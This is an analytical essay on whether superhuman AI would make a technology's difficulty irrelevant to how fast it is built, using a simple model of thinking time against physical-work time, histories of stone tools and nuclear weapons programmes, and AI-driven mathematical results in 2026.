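# Whether very capable AI would make the difficulty of a technology irrelevant to how fast it is built

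## The claim that technology timelines depend on difficulty

AI companies already use their AI systems to do part of the work of building new ones. Many people who study the field expect that share to grow until AI does all of the work, including coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and managing the project. Progress in AI could then become self-reinforcing, since each generation of systems would design a better one. This runaway progress is usually called an intelligence explosion.

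Enormous numbers of AIs better than the best human scientists would surely bring forward some technologies outside the data centre. Some forecasters go much further and expect machines now found only in science fiction to arrive within a year or two. Others hold that technologies that are hard to develop would stay hard for an AI and would still come later than easy ones.

### The forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a group that tests the abilities of AI systems, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to take over invention and, a year or two into the process, to develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Molecular nanotechnology is hypothetical machinery that builds products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes part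 of it.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way there. AI reaches "adequacy" in a line of work when it can keep the work going at all without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the humans left. Cotra guessed in 2026 that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more year. Systems at that last stage could probably learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, including the skills of mining, electrical engineering and chip making. Automating the whole supply chain behind AI would then mostly require putting AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to operate.

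Cotra thinks that AI supremacy in that supply chain would bring supremacy in practically any physical task with a measurable result, including terraforming a planet. That may well be right, but supremacy is a comparison between builders and doesn't determine how long a task takes. An AI civilisation could be so good at terraforming that human help would only get in its way, and still need a thousand years to finish the job.

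Cotra allows extra time for physical work in her forecast. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she expected AIs that beat every human expert at remote computer work to appear in the early 2030s. She thought robots might let those AIs run the factories that make more AI within another year or two, but said she had "pretty wide uncertainty" about how hard this step would be.

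MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a slower forecast and argue for it more fully in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and the first people walking on the moon in mid-1929.

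Their reasoning starts from the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends they cite, the research effort AI can supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running AI rises about 2.5-fold and the systems use it about ten times as efficiently. Once AI's total research effort matches that of humans, the combined effort therefore grows far faster than before.

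In MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model, research effort has diminishing returns for two reasons. New ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and each extra researcher working in parallel adds less than the last. With both effects included, making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise 600-fold over the ten years, close to doubling every year. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold in their conservative scenario, which assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement.

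Research also takes experiments, equipment and waiting, as they acknowledge. To allow for this, they round the required increase in effort up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, which still leaves the conservative scenario with a thousand times more effort than it needs. They add that the overall pace is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply the century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This is a sound defence of the average, but it also shows how little can be inferred from the average about a particular invention, since the world could make a century of progress in a decade, in their sense, without producing one new medicine.

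### Denain and Ho's reply

JS Denain and Anson Ho published their essay in July 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, though they spoke only for themselves. They split the fast forecast into two claims. The first is that AI systems will far surpass human experts soon after AI takes over AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could build the sci-fi technologies in a couple of years, which would mean that the main thing the world lacks today is enough very able workers.

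Denain and Ho find the first half quite plausible because the obstacles they have looked at do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI doing its own software research would accelerate progress. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two, and thinks billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything could soon follow. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026.

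Many people have asked how AI would affect economic growth, but Denain and Ho say that work on when it would lead to particular technologies is missing. A growth rate is a poor guide to when a given machine will be built. They ask, for example, whether humans would have spread to the stars if AI raised world output a hundredfold. Others point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as proof that physical things can multiply very fast. Denain and Ho accept this but doubt that it carries over to AI. The closest thing to the work they want is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what future machines could do and how they might plausibly be built. They defend its record by citing a few successes, including early work on rockets and satellites. But it has mostly been done without explicit assumptions about AI, and they can think of only one public exception,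 a study of solar power by Damon Binder.

When people do argue about the second half, they often argue from precedent. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems, with their own mines, factories and robots, could keep multiplying even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Lee points to self-driving cars and delivery robots, which have taken far longer to spread than their early performance suggested. Cotra expects robots to improve the way language models did, through broad training on many tasks at once. Both precedents are real, but it is hard to see how either could settle when a technology unlike both will be built.

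"Unless AIs can do more or less anything", Denain and Ho reply, the date of each futuristic technology will still depend to a fair degree on its difficulty. This claim doesn't specify any dates, so someone who accepts it can still expect nanotechnology very soon.

Someone who believes the fast forecast can resist this claim in two ways. One is to say that AIs really will be able to do more or less anything. But fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind write, in a passage that appears in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, that even AI far beyond human level would not necessarily be omnipotent or able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects the light of a whole star. The other way is to grant that some technologies are harder than others but hold that a good enough builder would need only months longer for the harder ones. Everything on the list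 would then arrive within the same year or two, and the order would hardly matter. Cotra's forecast, which gives starships and nanotechnology a single date, fits this second argument better.

Denain and Ho propose that some people do the calculations, in three steps. The first is to pick one technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which would land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The definition has to be concrete because a probe that only flew past a star would be a different technology with a different timeline.

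The second step is to fix assumptions about the AI. One might assume that it can replace any remote worker and needs the computing power of a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Or one might specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The last step is to estimate how long those AIs would take, or what resources they would need. One can then compare the estimates under different assumptions, such as AIs working at human speed or a hundred times faster. Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that a billion AIs at the level of top human experts give a lower bound on what it could do, since smarter AIs could do at least as much.

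### What "difficult" means

The difficulty of a technology is the time and resources needed to develop it from a stated starting stock of knowledge and equipment. Lee asks what would happen if everyone employed in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because so much of what the staff know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The same chips would be far more difficult to make from this smaller starting stock. Cotra replies that AI developers would already have trained their systems on these tasks, which are lucrative, or that the AIs would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error would still require running the machines and spoiling some wafers.

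Difficulty is hard to measure even for work done entirely on a computer. METR rates a software task by the time it takes a human expert. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large human team needs might be closer to a task's "intrinsic difficulty". Her reason is that long projects can usually be divided into short ones. A school test of a hundred sums takes one child most of an hour, but a hundred children could finish it in half a minute by doing one sum each. Debugging one program can't be divided this way, and perhaps neither can a mathematician's year of work on a single hard conjecture. Such work goes faster only with quicker or better minds, not with more of them.

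For this forecast, intrinsic difficulty means the difficulty that remains for any builder, however able, even by the best route. This is narrower than anything METR measures. Nobody can infer it from the history of a human project, because the builders may have taken a bad route, waited for money or spent years on a mistake. That history gives at most an upper limit on intrinsic difficulty, and only for a builder who starts with the same knowledge and equipment.

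"Develop" can also mean inventing a thing, making the first one or making many, and these jobs differ greatly in size. Lee's example of delivery robots shows that a working machine can exist for years before it becomes widespread. The robots, which carry lunches along the pavement at four miles an hour, already worked well when Lee saw them on a university campus. Six years later the company was much bigger but its robots were still not everywhere, even though Lee knows of no major breakthrough that the hardware needed.

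For humanoid robots, Lee expects ten to twenty years between a fully capable prototype and a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. An industry that makes 10,000 robots a year and doubles its output every year would need about thirteen years to reach a hundred million a year, which is similar to Lee's estimate. If output doubled every three months, the same growth would take a little over three years. Neither calculation depends on how long the robot took to invent. A forecast that AI will "develop" near-light-speed spacecraft could refer to a sound design, one ship or a fleet, and the dates for these might be decades apart.

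### A simple model

Denain and Ho give no formula, but a very simple one expresses their point. Let C be the years of thinking work a project would take at the human pace: theory, design, planning, coding and anything else that goes faster with more, faster or better minds. Let P be the years of physical steps, such as experiments, tests, construction, transport and growth, which take time in the world however fast the builder thinks. If AI speeds up the thinking by a factor s, the whole project takes

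T = C/s + P

years. The factor s is the speed-up of the thinking as a whole, which is not the same as the number of AIs. A million of them might raise it only slightly if each step of the reasoning has to wait for the one before.

Human teams would finish a technology with C = 8 and P = 2 in ten years. A tenfold speed-up cuts the thinking to 0.8 years and the total to 2.8. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the thinking to about three days, but the total is still just over two years. The same limit applies in computing, where engineers call it Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part used to take.

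Three imaginary technologies, each ten years' work for humans, come apart once the thinking speeds up:

| Speed-up of thinking (s) | C = 10, P = 0 | C = 8, P = 2 | C = 2, P = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human pace) | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 years | 2.08 years | 8.02 years |
| 1,000 | 0.01 years | 2.008 years | 8.002 years |

How hard a technology has been for people is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take an AI, which depends on how the work divides between C and P. Cotra's forecast holds only if P, the time taken by physical steps, is no more than a year or two for a starship or for molecular nanotechnology. Better AI cannot make that true by thinking faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for experiments has the same problem when applied to a single project. Ten times more thinking may offset the slowdown from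 experiments on average across all research, but in the formula no value of s makes up for a large P.

The formula treats P as fixed, but AI may shrink P as well as C, which would favour the case for fast development. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways this could happen. With abundant AI thinking available, researchers could learn more from existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most informative experiments. They could also run more experiments in parallel, and later have robots carry them out.

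Reducing the number of tests can save a lot of time. Suppose the two years of physical work in the example consist of eight three-month rounds of testing, and better planning makes four of them unnecessary. P falls to one year, and with a tenfold speed-up of the thinking, the project takes 1.8 years instead of 2.8. Keeping all eight rounds and raising the speed-up from tenfold to a thousandfold would have saved less than ten months.

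Planning of this kind reduces the number of rounds more easily than it shortens each round. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give human drug trials as an example of something hard to speed up, and say that some experiments have to be done in series. How small P can get depends on the technology and has to be worked out case by case.

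## Axes and nuclear weapons

As an example, Denain and Ho write in their Epoch AI essay that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe "regardless of who you are". Hardly anyone would disagree, but the reasons are less obvious. Both technologies exist, so their histories give some idea of what the work involved and how much of it a more able or better informed builder could have avoided.

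### The axe

The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers, early relatives of modern humans, struck large stones against a fixed anvil to break off sharp pieces. Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025), in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, date the first pebbles flaked while held in the hand to about 2.6 million years ago and the first handaxes to about 1.75 million. A handaxe is a large cutting tool, often teardrop-shaped, with no handle. Thinner, more symmetrical handaxes appeared about 700,000 years ago. The oldest known axe heads that probably had handles, from northern Australia, are somewhat under 50,000 years old. As far as archaeologists know, toolmakers had been breaking stones for about 1.5 million years before any of them made a handaxe.

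Modern people can learn to make a handaxe in weeks or months. Pargeter, Khreisheh and Stout (2019), in *Understanding stone tool-making skill acquisition*, gave 17 novices up to 90 hours of training with an experienced stoneworker in making the later, thinner kind of handaxe, like those from the 500,000-year-old site of Boxgrove in England. The researchers scored the results out of five, using measurements such as how much of the surface was left unflaked. Scores rose quickly for about 30 hours and then levelled off. The researchers extended each learner's curve and estimated that the median learner would need 225 hours to reach the top score, which is less than six weeks of full-time work. Individual estimates ranged from 121 to 441 hours.

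These extrapolations may be too low. Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues (2023) report in *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* that the learners levelled off well short of both modern experts and the makers of the Boxgrove handaxes. People with more than ten years of experience in crafts such as carpentry made better handaxes on their first attempt.

The training experiment also suggests that quick thinking may help people understand how to make a handaxe, but that they then need a lot of practice to make good ones. Early on, the learners who did better at puzzles that test planning and mental flexibility tended to make slightly better handaxes. The correlation was weak, with only 17 people, and had almost disappeared after about 40 hours. From then on, the people who practiced more hours per day improved most.

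The novices who learned to make handaxes in a few hundred hours had a teacher, finished handaxes to copy and modern human brains, all advantages the inventors lacked. Tennie and colleagues argue that what a toolmaker can invent alone depends on the species. An early handaxe was probably beyond *Sahelanthropus*, an ape-like creature that lived about seven million years ago, but some populations of *Homo erectus* may have been able to work it out for themselves. Nor was anyone trying to invent the handaxe during the million and a half years before it appeared. The long wait is therefore evidence of how much depends on the builder and the starting stock of knowledge, and tells us almost nothing about the handaxe's intrinsic difficulty.

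The handaxe is a special case because ability and know-how were all its makers lacked. They already had suitable stone and something to hit it with. More able minds could therefore turn an impossible object into a few weeks' work, but this is limited encouragement for someone who expects AI to make difficulty irrelevant.

A smith with a bar of steel can forge an axe head in a day, but making the steel takes mines, fuel and furnaces. Anyone starting without these would first have to set them up on a small scale. However well they understood axes, they would still have to dig up ore and heat it.

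Building a nuclear weapon takes steel and much else. Anyone who can build one from scratch will be able to make a steel axe along the way, but the reverse is false. This is the best argument that nuclear weapons are harder to build than axes "regardless of who you are", because it holds however clever the builder is. The exceptions are very unusual starting points, such as owning an almost finished bomb and nothing to make an axe from. The argument shows only that the weapon takes longer, not whether a very capable builder would need a few weeks longer or decades longer.

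### The Manhattan Project as a schedule

The United States officially created the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, on 13 August 1942, according to the National Park Service. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates the first test explosion to 16 July 1945, 35 months later. American aircraft dropped the next two bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in early August.

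The Manhattan Project grew very fast. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that the bomb was still mostly an idea on paper in late 1942. He found from a once-secret personnel report that 125,310 people were working on it 22 months later. So many left and had to be replaced that roughly half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945, about one American in 250.

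Most of them were building or running factories. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning particular forms of uranium or plutonium, and this is very hard to make. The main plants for it were at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state. Scientists designed the weapons themselves at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Brookings and Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, both give the spending to the end of 1945:

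| Site or purpose | Spending (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |

Wellerstein concludes that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced fissile material and only 4% on Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of all spending was listed in the accounts as "plant", which probably means construction and other one-off purchases, and the rest went on operating costs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

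Wellerstein makes a similar point about wartime Germany. German physicists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but their understanding was not very far from what a bomb required. Germany never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial programme.

None of this directly shows how many months faster thinking would have saved, because work in a cheap laboratory can delay an expensive factory. The largest savings would probably have come before the project officially began. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and for the next three and a half years the work was mostly theory, small experiments and attempts to interest governments. Much faster thinkers could have shortened this period a lot, though they would still have had to measure how uranium behaves.

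The project's monthly accounts help show how much of the 35 months that followed could have been saved by faster thinking. Stan Norris, a biographer of the project's military head, copied them from the official history in a comment under Wellerstein's post on the workforce. The project spent about $100 million in its first twelve months, only 6% of what it had spent by the first test. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. During the first year, the planners were still choosing methods and designing the plants, so faster thinking would have helped most then. Even if it had eliminated that whole year, 23 of the 35 months would have remained.

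Some of those 23 months also depended on thinking. Los Alamos was still working on its designs in 1945, and engineers had to solve problems in the plants as they came up. If thinking held up the project for a third of that time, a builder who could think instantly would have gone from the official start to the first test in about fifteen months. The fraction is a guess, but a builder working with what America had in 1942 could hardly have cut the total to a few weeks. In the formula T = C/s + P, the plants made P large.

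Better minds would also have reduced the physical work. The project built three kinds of uranium plant at Oak Ridge, the plutonium works at Hanford, and heavy-water plants as a back-up that it barely used during the war. It built so many partly because its leaders did not know which methods would work. A builder who knew could have left out some of the plants. Because they were built at the same time, this would directly have saved money and labour, but the spare workers could then have finished the remaining plants sooner.

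Labour turnover also caused delays. On average, 17% of the construction workers at Oak Ridge and 20% of those at Hanford left every month, many of them because of illness or poor conditions. Reliable robots would have avoided this problem, but they would have been an advantage separate from fast thinking, and a forecaster who relies on them has to explain where they come from.

Soviet scientists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and spies had sent them a good deal about the American design. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project employed about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American one. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Soviet Union had just been through a ruinous war, but having much of the thinking done in advance does not seem to have made the industrial effort small.

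### A design from public sources

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment, named for the worry that an unknown number of other countries would get the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no background in weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified information.

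The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has reconstructed much of what happened. The laboratory started the project with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and get help with unclassified computing. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. The physicists chose a harder type of weapon over a simpler one they could have finished sooner, partly because the problem appealed to them more. They completed the design at the end of 1966 after about three person-years of work, spread over nearly three years because they worked part-time.

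Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most, so its wartime work came to a few thousand person-years. Comparing the two efforts exaggerates the fall in design work, because Los Alamos also made and tested real weapons. But some of the fall was real, and the physicists themselves explained why. Los Alamos had far more scientists, with more experience, and some were among the best in the world, but the newcomers had two decades of published physics and knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

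It is less certain that their weapon would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that censors removed most of the laboratory's assessment from the public version. In the part that remains, the laboratory's calculations differed from some of the physicists' numbers, and its reviewers thought that confidence in the predicted power of the explosion was unwarranted. But Dobson remembered a senior weapons designer, James Frank, saying that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025, Frank also introduced the official briefings by calling the experiment a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. The design was probably good enough to worry about, but nobody built the weapon to test it.

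Wellerstein explains the doubt by arguing that the hard part of designing a nuclear weapon since 1945 has been gaining confidence that it will work. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence from thousands of test explosions, which they used to correct their equations. The young physicists thought their own weapon was credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. If they were right, even designing some weapons requires physical experiments.

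The experiment also left out almost everything that had made the Manhattan Project expensive. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had the laboratories and factories it needed, and an appendix to their report listed plutonium production as the major expense. Public knowledge had made designing a bomb much easier, but a real country would still have needed the plants to build one.

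### Why later programmes took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that countries that started later took longer to build nuclear weapons. If knowledge were the main obstacle, they should have been faster. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) counts seventeen dedicated nuclear weapons projects, meaning those with a clear commitment from the country's top leaders.

| Projects launched | Number | Succeeded | Average time to the first bomb, if successful |
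|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Six of the later projects failed, and Iran's was still undecided when Hymans wrote. The seventeen-year average comes from only three successes, so the exact figure matters less than the finding that later projects took longer. Hymans accepts in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that a bomb has become technically easier to build, so something else must have slowed the later projects by more than the extra knowledge sped them up.

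Hymans blames management. Most of the early projects took place in countries where officials let scientists and engineers make technical decisions, as they did even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most of the later ones took place under rulers who could interfere as they liked and tried to motivate their scientists with fear and money.

In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of an Iraqi team building machines to enrich uranium how long the first one would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive part cracked on its first run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium. It then tried to make a single bomb quickly from reactor fuel it had bought years before, and that project stalled too.

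Iraq began its attempt to build a nuclear weapon with some fissile material, which had been the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project, but this was not enough. Libya bought a wide range of equipment from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

China was poor and politically chaotic in the 1950s and 1960s, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives much of the credit to the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who saw himself as a servant of the experts. Chinese scientists also had Soviet help in the early years.

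Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries accept inspections and limits on trade in nuclear technology. Hymans argues that the treaty doesn't explain the slowdown, because these controls were weak until the early 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. Air strikes don't explain it well either. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 pushed Saddam into a serious weapons project. Poverty doesn't explain the slowdown, since the countries that failed had higher average incomes when they started than those that succeeded.

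These replies are good but don't quite establish that management was the cause. Hymans concedes that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure precisely, and people can easily judge a project badly managed because it failed. Average income is also a poor measure of industrial skill, especially in oil states such as Iraq and Libya. The countries with the strongest industries tended to try first, which left weaker ones for the later group. Poor management and weak industry probably both contributed, and seventeen cases are too few to separate their effects.

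On either reading, the date depended heavily on who the builder was. The later projects lost much of their time to fear, duplicated work and broken equipment. A well-organised workforce of expert-level AIs might avoid most of that waste, and it would then do much better than the average human project even without new ideas about physics.

But good management can save only so much time. China's project took nine years under leadership that Hymans considers brilliant, and the Manhattan Project took almost three with the resources of the world's largest economy. Neither went as fast as possible, but they suggest that a seventeen-year project would still take years with the waste removed, unless the builder also had much better means of construction.

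### "Easy nukes"

All of these projects had to contend with the difficulty of making fissile material. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that scientists in the 1930s or 1940s had discovered an easy way to build nuclear weapons, a scenario he calls "easy nukes". He thinks the consequences would have been horrendous and concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". The physicist Nielsen (2023) discusses this thought experiment in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

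Nielsen stresses that nobody could have taken the difficulty for granted beforehand. As far as anyone knew, some other physical or chemical process might have produced an equally powerful explosion cheaply. The expense came from the particular route that was physically possible, not from the energy itself. At about five cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy in an explosion equal to a thousand tons of TNT would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

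Experts got this kind of question wrong in both directions. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives. He said the atomic bomb would never go off. His experience was with chemical explosives and was no guide to a bomb that worked on different principles. Physicists could judge better only because they had new theory and had measured how the relevant materials behave.

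A very capable AI in 1935, like the physicists of the time, would have needed measurements to know whether a bomb could be built in a garage or would require a country full of factories. It might have asked the right questions much sooner and designed better experiments to answer them. Its intelligence could also have helped it look for the best way to build a bomb, but would not have changed how difficult that was.

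A very capable AI might have found a better way to build nuclear weapons than people did. Nielsen considers the argument that easy nuclear weapons must be impossible because otherwise someone would already have stumbled on them and destroyed civilisation. The argument is weak because people can try only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter by chance. A searcher who understands the physics can go straight to the promising ones, and one who understands it better might find something that everyone else has missed.

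There is some evidence that no short cut to a nuclear weapon exists. Several governments have wanted the bomb badly enough to spend decades on it, and they had every reason to look for an easier way. Yet the National Security Archive still describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Eighty years of searching is decent evidence about what people can find, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could find. For a machine that nobody has yet tried to build, there is no comparable search.

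## Mathematical proofs, where no physical work is needed

Proving a theorem takes time to think, access to earlier work and perhaps a computer, but no uranium, factories or test explosions. In the formula T = C/s + P, the time for physical steps, P, is close to zero, and nearly all the time is spent thinking. If enough capability can make difficulty irrelevant in any field, it should do so first in mathematics.

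Without P, the formula becomes T = C/s. If AI speeds up the thinking equally on every problem, the ratio between the times for hard and easy problems stays the same. Suppose one problem would take human mathematicians a year and another a hundred years. With thinking 10,000 times as fast, the first takes 53 minutes and the second a little under four days, a difference that anyone who plans in months can ignore. The harder problem can take less time than the easier one only if AI speeds up some kinds of thinking more than others.

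### The results of 2026

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged that AI models could solve problems at about the level of a math contest. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, notes that this assessment was out of date by May. That month an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when certain polynomial formulas can be reversed. Other people had verified the answer by the next morning.

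On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 more problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Three days later Anthropic published a proof by Claude of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that certain algebraic quantities have no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, by therandomarchivist, describes a seventy-page paper with about 73,000 lines of computer-checkable code.

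*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them, to find out how unusual the recent wave of resolved problems was. In six months, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. AI systems, and people working with them, resolved most of the problems in the recent wave.

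Mentions measure attention rather than difficulty, since papers may cite a problem often because many other results depend on it. But the ranking does show that AI has solved some problems people cared about.

AI has evidently been proving things as well as finding counterexamples, single cases that prove a general claim false. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) put most of the AI results into two groups. Some were counterexamples, and others applied known techniques to problems where human experts had not used them. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which weakens the suspicion that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples.

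### Navier–Stokes as a project

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had found a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

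OpenAI began the work on 1 September with easier problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours settling a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes and found the proof in 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's output. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

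Credit for the result is disputed, because a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

The Euler problem took about 5,000 agent-hours and Navier–Stokes about 880,000, or 176 times as many. Yet the harder problem took less than twice as long by the clock, because OpenAI used a hundred times as many agents. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have used more agents than it needed and the larger group could learn from the earlier result. Still, it suggests that someone with plenty of computing power can solve a harder problem without taking much longer, by spending more money.

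That works only if the agents can share the work. A single agent would need a century to put in 880,000 hours, but it might have found the proof much sooner, since thousands of agents on one problem probably repeat much of each other's work. OpenAI has not said how long a smaller team would have taken. Even so, the project is evidence that many agents can usefully work on one hard conjecture at the same time, which was far from obvious beforehand.

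### Whether harder problems took longer

The length of time a problem had been open was a poor guide to when AI solved it:

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (Erdős) | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November 2026 | 167 |
| VP versus VNP | 1979 | 23 November 2026 | 47 |

The youngest of these problems was the last to be solved. Four famous cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that gaps of many decades between problems can shrink to weeks or days.

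Computing cost seems to track difficulty more closely. On 26 November a student in France launched a website where anyone with an ordinary AI subscription could set an agent to work on open problems. Within days the site had marked 2,616 as solved (Tom's Guide, *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*). Many were minor questions about integer sequences, and for some others the agents had answered misstated versions of the problem.

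Well-known research problems cost more, though not much more. In August OpenAI's Astra model solved ten of them for about $2,000 of tokens, or $200 each, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on any of them. In September OpenAI spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, the Clay Institute's list of seven, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. That effort produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

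The October release fits the same pattern. An unreleased model produced most of the results by one fixed procedure, using on average about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's publicly available models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, both related to Millennium problems. One was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had also thought far out of reach. Anthropic had already published an unsuccessful attempt by Claude at the full hypothesis in August, so the November proof came after two companies had worked on the problem for months.

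All these costs are for problems that AI solved. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release and got solutions to 372, or 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company did not publish data on the problems the model failed to solve. Nobody outside the company can therefore compare the solved and unsolved problems yet, which would be the best way to check whether AI fails more often on problems that people find harder.

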